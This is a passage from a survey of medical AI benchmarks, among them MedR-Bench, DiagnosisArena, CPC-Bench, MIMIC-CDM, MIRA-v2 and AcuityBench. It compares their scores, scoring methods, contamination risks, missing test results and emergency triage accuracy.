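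*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedR-Bench, which has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases built from reports published after July 2024. It assesses whether a model can request the right tests, make the diagnosis and plan treatment. GPT-4o breaks each explanation into steps and checks them against web pages. If a model writes ten steps about the woman with chest pain and two only repeat the case, its efficiency is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. If seven of the other eight agree with medical sources, its factuality is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.88. If it covers three of the five steps in the reference, its completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60.

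Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *DiagnosisArena* from 1,113 reports in 28 specialties, selected from 4,175 in ten leading journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. A model lists five diagnoses in order of confidence. GPT-4o labels each one identical to the reference, relevant or irrelevant, and only "identical" counts as correct. The benchmark does not score the model's reasons, so it is at level 2.

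CPC-Bench uses the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that began in 1923. In each, an expert who usually had no part in the patient's care works through the case before hearing the answer. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) collects 7,102 conferences and defines ten tasks, several of which use 377 cases from 2015 to February 2025. In one task, the model lists evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and a judge compares the list with the expert's. DiReCT's annotations cannot record evidence against a rival diagnosis.

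| Benchmark | Cases | Correct answers (2025) | Score for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | 897 | o3: 47% on one attempt, 65% on at least one of ten. DeepSeek-R1: 32% and 48% | DeepSeek-R1 covered 64% of the article's reasons |
| MedR-Bench, diagnosis | 957 | DeepSeek-R1: 90% with all test results, 72% after one round of requesting tests | With all results, the best model covered 83% of the reference steps |
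| MedR-Bench, treatment | 496 | Baichuan-M1: 31% | The highest coverage was 78% |
| DiagnosisArena | 1,113 | o3: 51%. o1: 31%. DeepSeek-R1: 18% | None |
| CPC-Bench | 377 | o3: 60% ranked first, 84% in its top ten | A separate task scores evidence for and against |

### How far answers and reasons diverge

On MedCaseReasoning, DeepSeek-R1 covered about two thirds of the doctors' reasons but got only a third of diagnoses right at the first attempt. On MedR-Bench, every model got more than 80% of diagnoses right when given all the test results, but most left out 20% to 30% of the reference steps. Both benchmarks draw on the same free archive, PubMed Central. The likeliest explanation for the difference in accuracy is that MedCaseReasoning cuts the article off before the decisive evidence and selects cases that need more inference. If so, accuracy depends mostly on how much of the article the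 model sees, and coverage of the reasons is more stable.

Models can rank differently on their answers than on their reasons. MedReason-8B, a small model trained on medical reasoning that larger models generated, answered correctly more often than Llama 3.1 8B (25% against 16% on one attempt) but covered fewer of the reasons (41% against 45%).

Recall also makes models look better in two ways. Longer reasoning tends to score higher, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and recall across the models. And when a model had solved a case at least once in ten attempts, Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a successful attempt. They could not score o3 because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a fairer approach, which counts invented facts as well as recalled ones.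 Among the open models tested there, the model with the best recall did not have the fewest invented facts.

The widest gap is in treatment. Most models' reasoning steps were more than 95% factual, but their plans matched the published one less than a third of the time. A mismatch is weak evidence of a bad plan, because two good doctors may treat the same disease differently, and a journal may have published a treatment because it was unusual. Extra advice probably doesn't explain the mismatches, since under the judging instructions that *Sage-Med* (2026) reproduces for this task, a plan that includes the reference treatment is still correct if it adds further care.

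Scores for choosing tests depend heavily on how the question is posed. In CPC-Bench, o3 picked an appropriate next test in 98% of cases, while in MedR-Bench the best model requested only 44% of the tests that the treating doctors had run. The CPC-Bench model reads a long, orderly account and proposes what to do next, and its plan gets full marks if the right test is one of several it includes. The MedR-Bench model starts with no test results and has to guess every test the doctors ran.

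Accuracy differs even among tests that use only NEJM conferences. Wu and colleagues ran o3 ten times on each of 302 conferences, and at least one answer was right in 62% of cases. Buckley and colleagues had o3 write one list of ten diagnoses for each of 377 conferences, and the list included the right one in 84%. Asking for a list pushes the model to name alternatives, while ten separate attempts may repeat the same diagnosis.

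### Open answers and multiple choice

Zhu and colleagues also turned DiagnosisArena into multiple-choice questions with four options, taking most of the wrong options from partly correct answers by o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This doubled o1's accuracy to 62% and raised that of Baichuan-M1, a much smaller medical model, from under 10% to 58%. A model can often eliminate wrong options without being able to name the disease, so the format hides most of the difference between the two models.

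The low open-answer scores partly result from the benchmark's design. Zhu and colleagues deleted every case that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Baichuan-M1 solved in two tries, so these three models were bound to score badly. They then kept only cases in which repeated attempts by DeepSeek-R1 agreed on a related diagnosis. Its 18% score therefore comes from cases where its answers were usually close to correct, but close answers receive no credit.

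### Rare and instructive patients

About half of MedR-Bench's diagnosis cases (491 of 957) involve a rare disease. In one DiagnosisArena case, a man in his mid-60s has palpitations, and scans show a thin, mobile strand below his aortic valve. Of the eight models whose answers Zhu and colleagues print, only o3-mini correctly diagnosed accessory mitral valve tissue, a leftover piece of valve. Four put papillary fibroelastoma, a benign heart tumour, first. Zhu and colleagues criticise DeepSeek-R1 for relying on reasoning suited to common diseases. This is a good habit in ordinary practice, since common diseases cause most symptoms. But it lowers a model's score on a benchmark made of unusual cases, and training on such cases could teach a model to overdiagnose rare conditions.

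Rare cases are useful too, because hospital benchmarks contain so few of them. MedCaseReasoning covers more than 30 specialties and articles from several countries, but CPC-Bench's conferences all come from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. On MedR-Bench, models diagnosed rare diseases about as accurately as common ones. Only treatment planning was worse for rare diseases, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 27%, compared with 31% for common ones.

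### Hindsight and the choice of normal findings

Case reports, like discharge summaries, are written in hindsight. They omit most of the false leads and keep the details that turned out to matter, so the model reads an account that already points toward the diagnosis. Even the list of tests is a clue, since an unusual scan shows what the doctors suspected.

Buckley and colleagues revealed each case in stages to measure how much diagnostic accuracy depends on the later parts of the story. After the first event, such as the patient's symptoms at home months earlier, o3 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten in 27% of cases, and by the fifth event this had risen by 29 points. Much of this gain is legitimate, because doctors also learn from new results. The test does not reach level 4, because it compares each list with the final diagnosis rather than with what a doctor would have thought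 at that stage.

Normal findings in a case report also help the model, though less obviously. A sentence such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (no swollen lymph nodes) appears because a doctor thought to check and the author thought the result worth reporting. When Buckley and colleagues deleted these findings, the share of cases in which models ranked the right diagnosis first fell by about 4–5%. The effect is modest, but a doctor seeing a patient has to decide which of hundreds of possible abnormalities to check for.

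The conferences have one advantage over ordinary case reports, which is that the expert usually reasons without knowing the answer. The reference reasoning is therefore a real attempt at diagnosis, even though the presentation is edited. In MedCaseReasoning and MedR-Bench, both the facts and the reasons come from people who knew how the case ended.

### Cases the models may have read already

Language models learn from public text, including open-access articles, so a model may have read a case report and remember the diagnosis. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, Qiu and colleagues chose July 2024 as the starting date for their case reports. This worked for OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose training data ended in October 2023 and June 2024. They could not be sure about the other three models, whose developers did not disclose a date. Models released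 in 2026 have probably trained on text from after July 2024, so the starting date now offers little protection.

The other two groups looked for signs of contamination in the scores. Zhu and colleagues found no clear change in accuracy with the year of publication, although Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on 2024 articles in a pilot, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier ones. Buckley and colleagues found similar results on newer conferences, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. These checks are reassuring about models from 2025, but they would miss contamination that affected every year equally, and each new model needs its own check.

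Wu and colleagues published 13,092 MedCaseReasoning cases for training, which further complicates comparisons between models. Training on them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 16% to 28% on single attempts. Its score on the NEJM conferences, which were not in the training set, also rose from 21% to 31% with ten attempts, so it learned more than particular cases. But it is unfair to compare a model trained on these cases with one that was not, and commercial developers rarely say whether theirs were. The best remedy is a steady supply of new cases, which Wu and colleagues' automatic pipeline could provide cheaply.

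### Scores from 2026

*Jev in Medicine* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol answered 82.4% of DiagnosisArena's 915 multiple-choice questions correctly, 20 points above o1's 2025 score. It still scored 79.2% with reasoning switched off, so the multiple-choice version seems to require little extended reasoning. The o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scores on open answers are more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better.

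In May 2026, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues compared models across 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks* and found MedCaseReasoning among the hardest of those with open-ended answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the benchmarks with checkable answers, mostly multiple choice, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. Warner and colleagues also found that some newer models can correct poor reference answers. As models improve, errors in the benchmark cases converted from articles will account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

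### What an emergency clinician would miss

The woman with chest pain would probably never appear in a case report, because a lung clot three weeks after a knee replacement is a textbook event. A journal would want something stranger, such as a clot that had crossed a hole in the heart and caused a stroke. A patient whose chest pain comes from a strained muscle is even less publishable, so a benchmark built from case reports has almost no patients with nothing seriously wrong. The four benchmarks also don't score triage or disposition.

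An emergency clinician also has to collect the facts that a case report supplies. *Hx2Dx* (2026), which has models take the history and choose the examinations, concludes that current models are weaker at gathering evidence than at putting it together. *KlinikeBench* (2026) found a similar gap, with Claude Opus 5 reaching the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completing the required tool steps in only 44.1%.

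Researchers can make a case report work more like a consultation. *Graph of States* (2026) does this with DiagnosisArena by giving the model only the main complaint and a basic physical examination, then revealing each test result when the model requests it. But the results still come from the published article. In MedR-Bench, which works in a similar way, a model that requests a sensible test missing from the article is told only that no information is available. In a real emergency department, the test would come back, usually normal, and the doctor could rule out a disease.

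## Which benchmarks make a model work through a real patient's record?

MedAlign, MIMIC-CDM and MIRA-v2 come closest to making a model work through a real patient's record. MedAlign gives the model a long record and a clinician's instruction to carry out. MIMIC-CDM and MIRA-v2 start with little more than the patient's story, and the model has to request the examination, blood tests and scans before it names a disease. In 2026, the best models tested reached the right diagnosis for 84% of patients in MIMIC-CDM and 91% in MIRA-v2. But MIMIC-CDM covers only four diseases and MIRA-v2 only seven, and neither checks the model's reasons against a clinician's. A model also gets no result if it requests a test that the patient's real doctors never ordered.

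### MedAlign's instructions from clinicians

Fifteen clinicians submitted MedAlign's instructions through an online form. One instruction is to summarize the patient's last annual check-up, and another is to estimate the patient's risk of a stroke in the next seven days. Specialists in internal medicine, radiology and neurology submitted 92% of the instructions, and none of the 15 clinicians worked in emergency medicine.

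The clinicians wrote the instructions without seeing any records, which limited access to patient data. A keyword search then looked for records to fit each instruction. For instructions that could apply to any patient, the first record it found was relevant 59% of the time, compared with 38% for a record picked at random. Clinicians wrote the 303 reference answers as if someone had given the instruction on the last date in the record.

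Few of MedAlign's instructions concern diagnosis, and the model can read everything the doctors concluded up to that date. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered over years of notes, which is only part of making a good diagnosis.

Clinicians marked the answers of six model set-ups as right or wrong and ranked them. In 2023, GPT-4 got 35% wrong when it read each record in pieces and revised its answer after each piece. It got 40% wrong when it received only as much of the record as fitted into 32,000 tokens, and 48% with 2,000 tokens. The weakest model, MPT-7B-Instruct, got 68% wrong. Even so, Fleming and colleagues found that clinicians ranked GPT-4's 32,000-token answers slightly above its piece-by-piece answers, so an answer's rank partly reflects qualities other than correctness.

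These error rates are out of date. More than 80% of the records were too long for GPT-4's 32,000-token context window, and many current models accept far longer inputs.

### How MIMIC-CDM makes a model ask for tests

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built MIMIC-CDM (Clinical Decision Making) from 2,400 patients who came to the Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon).

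The researchers kept only patients whose first discharge diagnosis was one of these four. They dropped anyone whose history already named the disease, since most of these patients had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They removed the radiologist's conclusion from each radiology report and kept the description of the scan.

Suppose an invented patient has pain that began around the navel and moved overnight to the lower right of the abdomen. The test might run as follows:

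1. The model reads the history, which also mentions nausea and loss of appetite. It writes down its thoughts and requests a physical examination. The program returns the whole documented examination, including tenderness in the lower right abdomen.
2. The model requests a complete blood count. The program returns each test in that panel with its normal range, and the white cell count is high.
3. The model requests an MRI scan. The doctors never ordered one, so the program replies that no result is available and asks for another action.
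4. The model requests a CT scan. The report describes a swollen appendix filled with fluid but does not use the word "appendicitis".
5. The model gives its diagnosis and a treatment plan, which ends the case.

The program counts only the first disease the model names, though it accepts synonyms. Hager and colleagues also check whether the model requested the physical examination, preferably first, and at least one laboratory test from each category that guidelines require, such as pancreatic enzymes for pancreatitis. They don't penalise a model for skipping scans, because practice varies between doctors. For patients the model diagnoses correctly, they compare its treatment plan with guidelines and with the operations the patient had.

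### What the 2024 study found

The data agreement did not allow researchers to send MIMIC records to outside companies, so the study tested only downloadable models, all based on Meta's Llama 2. The three that could follow the step-by-step format correctly diagnosed 46% to 55% of patients. When they received all the relevant information at once, they correctly diagnosed 59% to 68%, so having to choose the tests lowered their accuracy by about 11 to 13 percentage points.

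Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the complete information. Three German residents averaged 87.5%, and a senior American doctor reached 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors on the same patients. The doctors did not try the version that required requesting the tests, so the study cannot show how much that would have lowered their scores.

The models also skipped basic steps. WizardLM did not ask for a physical examination in more than a third of cases, and OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 57% of the patients with pancreatitis. All three models had trouble reading results. Even with the normal range next to the number, the best recognised only 77% of high values as high.

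Extra information often made the models less accurate. For pancreatitis, Llama 2 Chat was 21.6 points more accurate with only the history and laboratory results than with everything. Reordering the same information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. These models could handle only about 2,400 words at a time, so the results are a poor guide to models from 2026, though the test itself is less dated.

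### MIRA and the conversation with the patient

In MIMIC-CDM, the model reads a history that a doctor has already taken. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) had a model take the history itself in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. Their system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), is an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through software. It uses GPT-4o to question a second model that plays the patient, and it orders tests, drugs and operations in a simulated hospital record system. The second model answers only from the history in the real patient's discharge summary, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

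Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on 574 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a pulmonary embolism, pancreatic cancer or one of the four abdominal conditions from MIMIC-CDM. MIRA can see only results from roughly the first 24 hours, so the task resembles an early assessment in the emergency department.

MIRA reached the right diagnosis for 88.9% of the patients, ranging from 72% for pneumonia to 99% for appendicitis. On 311 of them, Ferber and colleagues compared it with two groups of doctors who used the same simulated patients and tests. MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified doctors scored 71.1%.

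The comparison probably favors MIRA. The doctors worked in Germany and used an unfamiliar program that made them tick blood tests one by one from 246 options, without the ready-made panels hospitals normally offer. They ordered 28% of the blood tests in the real record, while MIRA ordered 51%.

Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the diagnosis at discharge. This excludes people who became ill with something else in hospital, but also patients whose illness first looked like another disease. By definition, the doctors had diagnosed almost all the remaining patients correctly.

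### MIRA-v2 and the 2026 agent study

MIRA-v2 is the same set without its 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, leaving 551 patients and seven conditions. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, dropped these patients because their cases depend heavily on images and often involve planning treatment for a known cancer. The study's agent also has up to ten turns to question a simulated patient and request results. Most of the models ran on the researchers' own computers, which a hospital might prefer for privacy.

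| Model | MIRA-v2 (551 patients) | MIMIC-CDM (2,400 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen-3.5 | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| GLM-5 | 89.7% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 88.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 85.3% | Not tested |

The previous best score by a downloadable model on MIMIC-CDM was 70.5%, so progress since 2024 has been fast. MIRA-v2 is already so easy that it doesn't separate the best models. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3.5 differ by about four patients.

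Some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. In one case, the radiology report suggested epiploic appendagitis, an inflamed tag of fat on the outside of the colon, and the agent repeatedly made that diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis because the coding system in use had no code for epiploic appendagitis. Physicians reviewed 181 cases and, in about eight, judged the agent's diagnosis valid and the recorded one invalid.

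Zhang and colleagues were mostly interested in whether a hospital could tell when to trust the agent. They ran each case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. In 272 cases the diagnoses were nearly identical, and the agent was right in all but three. The other 279 cases, which a doctor would review, contained 49 errors. This check uses about five times as much computation as a single run.

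They also removed the simulated patient's history, so the patient made up symptoms. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy, counted per patient over the five runs, fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The five diagnoses agreed less often, which was a useful warning of the drop in accuracy. The probability the model assigned to its own words was a poor warning, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy fell.

### Fixed answers and a wider range of tasks

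MR-Bench, which Ren and colleagues introduced in their 2026 survey, turns patient records into multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 250 from each of four periods, to test whether models cope with changes in practice over time. In one task, they hide part of the patient's prescription list and ask the model which of eight drugs belong there. Some of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with the right one. In the other task, the model chooses the procedures the patient had, and the wrong options come from other patients.

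Ren and colleagues chose questions with fixed answers because open answers need a judge, and judges disagree. When they had two versions of GPT-4.1 score the same answers to another medical benchmark, HealthBench, the full version gave 0.247 and the smaller one 0.420.

GPT-5 had the highest average score on MR-Bench, at 64%, with 74% on procedures and 54% on drugs. Training on exam-style questions did not reliably help. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored 17% higher than the general model it was built from on older benchmarks, but 27% lower on MR-Bench.

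Scores of about 60% are hard to interpret because the right answer is whatever the patient's doctors did, and another doctor might reasonably have prescribed a different drug from the list. The model also receives the diagnoses at the start, so it doesn't have to work them out. Ren and colleagues write that the patient histories come from progress notes, to avoid the hindsight in discharge summaries. But MR-Bench, like DiReCT, draws on MIMIC-IV, so its text almost certainly comes from discharge summaries.

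MedHELM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, covers many clinical tasks, not just one or two decisions. That breadth helps in choosing a general-purpose model, but a model can have a good average and still do poorly on any one task.

### What each benchmark scores

| Benchmark | Answer | Choice of tests | Treatment | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlign | Clinicians mark it right or wrong and rank it | Not scored | Not scored separately | Not scored |
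| MIMIC-CDM | First disease named, against the discharge diagnosis | Whether the model requests the examination and the laboratory tests in guidelines | Against guidelines and the operations the patient had | Not scored |
| MIRA | Diagnosis, against the discharge diagnosis | Overlap with what the real doctors ordered | Drugs against guidelines, operations against the record | Not scored |
| MIRA-v2, as Zhang and colleagues used it | Diagnosis, against the discharge diagnosis | Not scored | Not scored | Only analysed for signs of uncertainty |
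| MR-Bench | Drugs or procedures, against the record | Not scored | This is the answer | Not scored |

All five are at level 2 on the first section's scale, although MIMIC-CDM and MIRA also score steps on the way to the answer. Only one score depends on the order of tests, MIMIC-CDM's check on whether the model examines the patient first.

MIMIC-CDM checks a model's choice of tests against guidelines, which list the tests that a patient with the disease should have, while MIRA's choices are compared with the patient's record, which shows what one group of doctors ordered. Ferber and colleagues measure the overlap with the record by the Tversky distance, which runs from 0 for identical orders to 1 for no overlap and counts each extra test twice as heavily as each missed one. If the doctors ordered ten tests and the model ordered eight, six of them the same, the model has two extra tests and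 four missed ones, so the distance is 1 − 6 ÷ (6 + 2 × 2 + 4) = 0.57. For blood tests, MIRA averaged 0.61 and the board-certified doctors 0.78.

Models in MIMIC-CDM write out their reasoning before every request, and this text could be used to score changes of belief at level 4. The scoring would also need clinicians' judgements at each step, which nobody has collected for MIMIC-CDM.

### Tests that the real doctors never ordered

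A benchmark that replays a hospital record can return only the results in that record, just as MedR-Bench can return only those in its case reports. MIMIC-CDM has 1,325 abdominal ultrasound reports for 2,400 patients, so at least 1,075 patients have none. Ordering an ultrasound first is sensible because it can spare a young patient the radiation of a CT scan, but a model that does so will often get no result.

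Hager and colleagues argue that it is acceptable to limit a model to the test results in the patient's record. MIMIC-IV holds everything the hospital collected during the stay, so it should include the information needed for the diagnosis, and doctors also have to cope when a scanner is unavailable. Both points are fair, but the first shows only that the tests the real doctors chose were enough to reach the diagnosis. A model that takes a different, equally good approach may need a test that was never done.

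The woman with chest pain could be a MIRA-v2 patient, since that benchmark includes pulmonary embolism. Her doctors might have skipped the D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots, because it is usually raised after surgery. A model that requested it would then get no result. The model also could not follow her troponin over several hours, because MIMIC-CDM and MIRA keep only the first value of each laboratory test. Missing results may also be clues, since a model could guess from the lack of a scan of her aorta that her doctors never seriously suspected a tear.

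Results can also be missing because nobody recorded them. One MIRA-v2 patient with a urinary tract infection had no urine test on file, and the agent's diagnosis changed from run to run. Ferber and colleagues had two physicians review 600 cases and excluded 26 that lacked essential information, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital. Hager and colleagues excluded every patient without laboratory tests or abdominal imaging. These exclusions make the test fairer, but they also remove patients whose doctors rightly decided against a scan.

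The problem also affects the scoring. When MIRA orders an extra test, the Tversky distance counts it as overuse, even if the test would have found the disease sooner.

One remedy is to generate the missing test results. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DiagGym on MIMIC-IV records to write a plausible result for any test. In an automatic check on 863 patients, 96.9% of DiagGym's sequences of results were free of contradictions, compared with 88.8% for a simulator based on DeepSeek-V3. DiagGym's laboratory values varied slightly less than real ones.

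DiagGym receives the patient's final diagnosis before it writes a result, so its results may fit the disease too neatly. One real patient in MIRA-v2 had classic symptoms of early appendicitis but a normal CT scan, and a simulator given the diagnosis may rarely write a normal CT report for such a patient. The group that built DiagGym also trained a diagnostic agent in it and then tested the agent there against other models, which gives their agent an advantage.

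Qiu and colleagues also test single decisions, in which the model sees a patient's real results so far and chooses the next test or a diagnosis. This avoids invented results. But they score the choice against a physician-checked version of what happened to that patient, so a good test that nobody ordered may be marked wrong.

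## Which benchmarks cover the emergency department, and what do they ask for?

Besides ER-Reason, three benchmarks use large numbers of real emergency department visits. The model must predict what the hospital later recorded, such as whether the patient was admitted. In a fourth, *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges how urgently someone needs care, but most of the cases are online posts and chatbot conversations. None of the four includes an emergency physician's written reasoning about a patient, and their main scores depend only on the prediction or the urgency level.

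### Forecasts made at triage

Xie and colleagues' MIMIC-IV-ED benchmark has three tasks. At triage, the model estimates the chance that the hospital will admit the patient and the chance of a "critical outcome", meaning death in hospital or transfer to the ICU within 12 hours. When the patient leaves the ED, the model estimates the chance that they will return within 72 hours.

A simple neural network did best on both triage tasks, with an AUROC of 0.822 for admission and 0.883 for critical outcomes. Decision trees came within 0.003 of its scores, and a network that also used five years of diagnosis codes did slightly worse. A points score that uses only seven variables, which a nurse could add up by hand, reached 0.846 for critical outcomes. Returns within 72 hours were much harder to predict, with no model scoring above 0.700.

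Xie and colleagues also tested the triage nurse's ESI level as a predictor on its own. It scored 0.711 for admission and 0.804 for critical outcomes. The models scored higher, but they apparently had the nurse's rating along with the other variables, since the ESI level ranks second among the variables that mattered most for predicting admission. That makes their lead over the nurses less impressive.

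AUROC also summarises performance across every possible cut-off, while a hospital has to choose one. At the cut-offs in the paper, the decision trees caught 81% of patients with a critical outcome and flagged 21% of patients without one. Treating ESI levels 1 and 2 as high risk caught 87% but flagged 36% of patients without a critical outcome. Even with the trees, only about one flagged patient in five had a critical outcome.

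Xie and colleagues split the benchmark's data by visit, so the same patient can appear in both the training and the test set, which may raise scores slightly. Their summary lists shortness of breath as the complaint in only 0.3% of visits, which is implausibly low for an ED. The program that sorted the complaints probably missed other wordings, such as "dyspnea".

### MC-BEC's three time scales

MC-BEC tests forecasts over minutes, hours and days. The shortest-range task is to predict decompensation, when a patient whose vital signs were normal develops a heart rate above 110, a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or an oxygen saturation below 90%. The model is given the first 15 minutes of monitoring after the patient gets a room and predicts whether this will happen in the next 60, 90 or 120 minutes. Chen and colleagues exclude patients whose vital signs are already abnormal, because the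 forecast would be trivial. The woman with chest pain, whose heart rate was 112 at triage, would be excluded.

The second task is to predict whether the patient will go home or be admitted. Chen and colleagues remove anything that would reveal the decision, such as a request for a consultation with the admitting team. The third is to predict whether the patient will return to the ED within 3, 7 or 14 days.

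The table gives the best AUPRC for each task. Guessing would score about the same as the share of positive cases.

| Benchmark | Task | Share of positive cases | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie et al. | Admission | 47% | 0.80 |
| Xie et al. | Critical outcome | 6% | 0.39 |
| Xie et al. | Return within 72 hours | 3% | 0.17 |
| MC-BEC | Decompensation within 60 minutes | 11% | 0.33 |
| MC-BEC | Decompensation within 120 minutes | 17% | 0.40 |
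| MC-BEC | Admission | 37% | 0.87 |
| MC-BEC | Return within 3 days | 5% | 0.11 |
| MC-BEC | Return within 14 days | 12% | 0.25 |

Decompensation forecasts at 60 minutes are therefore about three times better than guessing, but still produce many false alarms. Returns are hard to predict in both benchmarks, probably in part because they depend on things the record doesn't include, such as whether the patient could get an appointment elsewhere.

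### Missing data and bias

Chen and colleagues also test how a model performs on different types of data. For these tests they use a single model trained on all the tasks, which has a lower baseline score (0.25 for decompensation within 60 minutes).

In the first test, they train the model repeatedly, adding one type of data each time, and check whether the score rises. For admission it mostly did, from 0.71 with only basic information to 0.82 with everything. For decompensation, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.15 as they added orders, laboratory results and radiology reports, then rose again with monitoring data. More information can evidently make a model's predictions worse, as Hager and colleagues found with language models and abdominal pain.

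In the second test, they train the model on every type of data and then remove one type from the test cases, as might happen when a monitor is disconnected. Without continuous monitoring, the score for decompensation within 60 minutes fell from 0.25 to 0.14, not far above guessing. Without the list of orders, the score for admission fell from 0.82 to 0.73, the largest drop for that task. This suggests that the model predicts admission partly from what doctors have already decided to do, since a doctor who orders several tests and intravenous drugs probably expects the patient to stay.

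The bias test checks whether the model misses more cases in some groups than in others. Chen and colleagues choose a cut-off that catches 85% of positive cases in a separate set of patients, then compare the share caught in each group of test patients. The model caught 85% of the women who decompensated within 120 minutes and 94% of the men. It caught 82% of the Black patients who returned within 3 days and 63% of the White patients.

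A model can achieve a higher catch rate for a group by flagging more people in it, including many who would not have returned, so a higher rate is not always an advantage. Some groups are also small. The model caught every Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patient who decompensated within 60 minutes, but there were probably only a few such patients.

### What raw heart tracings add

*Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (2024) presents MDS-ED, which also uses the Boston records. It has 121,195 visits and much more detailed targets than the other two, with 1,428 diagnoses and 15 kinds of deterioration. It mainly tests whether a model does better when it receives the raw ECG signal in addition to routine data such as vital signs.

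The model with the raw waveforms scored higher, but some of the gain may come from a change of method, because that model was a deep neural network and the one for routine data was built from decision trees. MC-BEC allows a rough check, because its developers added waveforms last and kept the method the same. The score for admission rose from 0.80 to 0.82, and the score for decompensation within 60 minutes rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The decompensation gain is well within the margin of error, and the model already had minute-by-minute vital signs, which carry some of the same information as waveforms.

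### How AcuityBench tests a sense of urgency

AcuityBench has 914 cases from five public datasets. About four fifths are conversations from HealthBench or posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and the rest are short written cases and invented messages to a clinic. Each case has one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. People make this decision before reaching the hospital, whereas a nurse's ESI rating sorts people who have already arrived.

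For 247 cases, Linzmayer and colleagues could convert the original label directly. Five emergency physicians independently rated each of the other cases, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. The physicians agreed closely on 450 of these cases, but on the other 217 their agreement was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). Linzmayer and colleagues keep those 217 cases as a separate test, whereas most benchmarks would discard them or settle them by a vote.

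The main score uses the 527 cases with a single clear level. Each model answers in two ways, by choosing a level and by replying to the person in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 then reads the reply and decides which level it conveys. Its decisions matched those of human raters 75% to 84% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other (73%).

| Model | Chose the right level | Chose a level that was not urgent enough | Reply conveyed the right level | Reply was not urgent enough |
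|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

Half of the clear cases are emergencies, so a program that always answered "go to the emergency department now" would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored barely higher when it chose a level.

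All 12 models were more likely to understate the urgency when they replied in ordinary language than when they chose a label, so a benchmark that scored only labels would have missed the problem. A typical reply to an emergency began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mentioned the signs that call for emergency care only later. The increase was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model at choosing a label, and second largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest. Models released since then may score higher.

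On the 217 disputed cases, Linzmayer and colleagues ran each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. No model matched closely. On one measure, the two spreads differed by 0.8 to 1.0 levels on the four-level scale. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a second panel of physicians would probably not have reproduced the first panel's ratings either.

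Linzmayer and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain what they disagreed about and pick a level. An expert physician reviewed 20 of these answers and rated the explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the model's chosen level in 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in 6. This is the only review in the four benchmarks in which a clinician judged a model's explanations, and it covers one model.

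### How often triage nurses choose the right level

Benchmarks that score a model against the ESI level in the record, as ER-Reason's triage task does, assume that the nurse was right, which is often doubtful. When 87 trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States rated standard written scenarios, they matched the official answer 59% of the time, doing best on scenarios of medium urgency (76%) and worst on the most urgent ones (44%). Reported agreement between people who rate the same patients ranges from moderate to very high (a kappa of 0.46 to 0.91), according to *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*.

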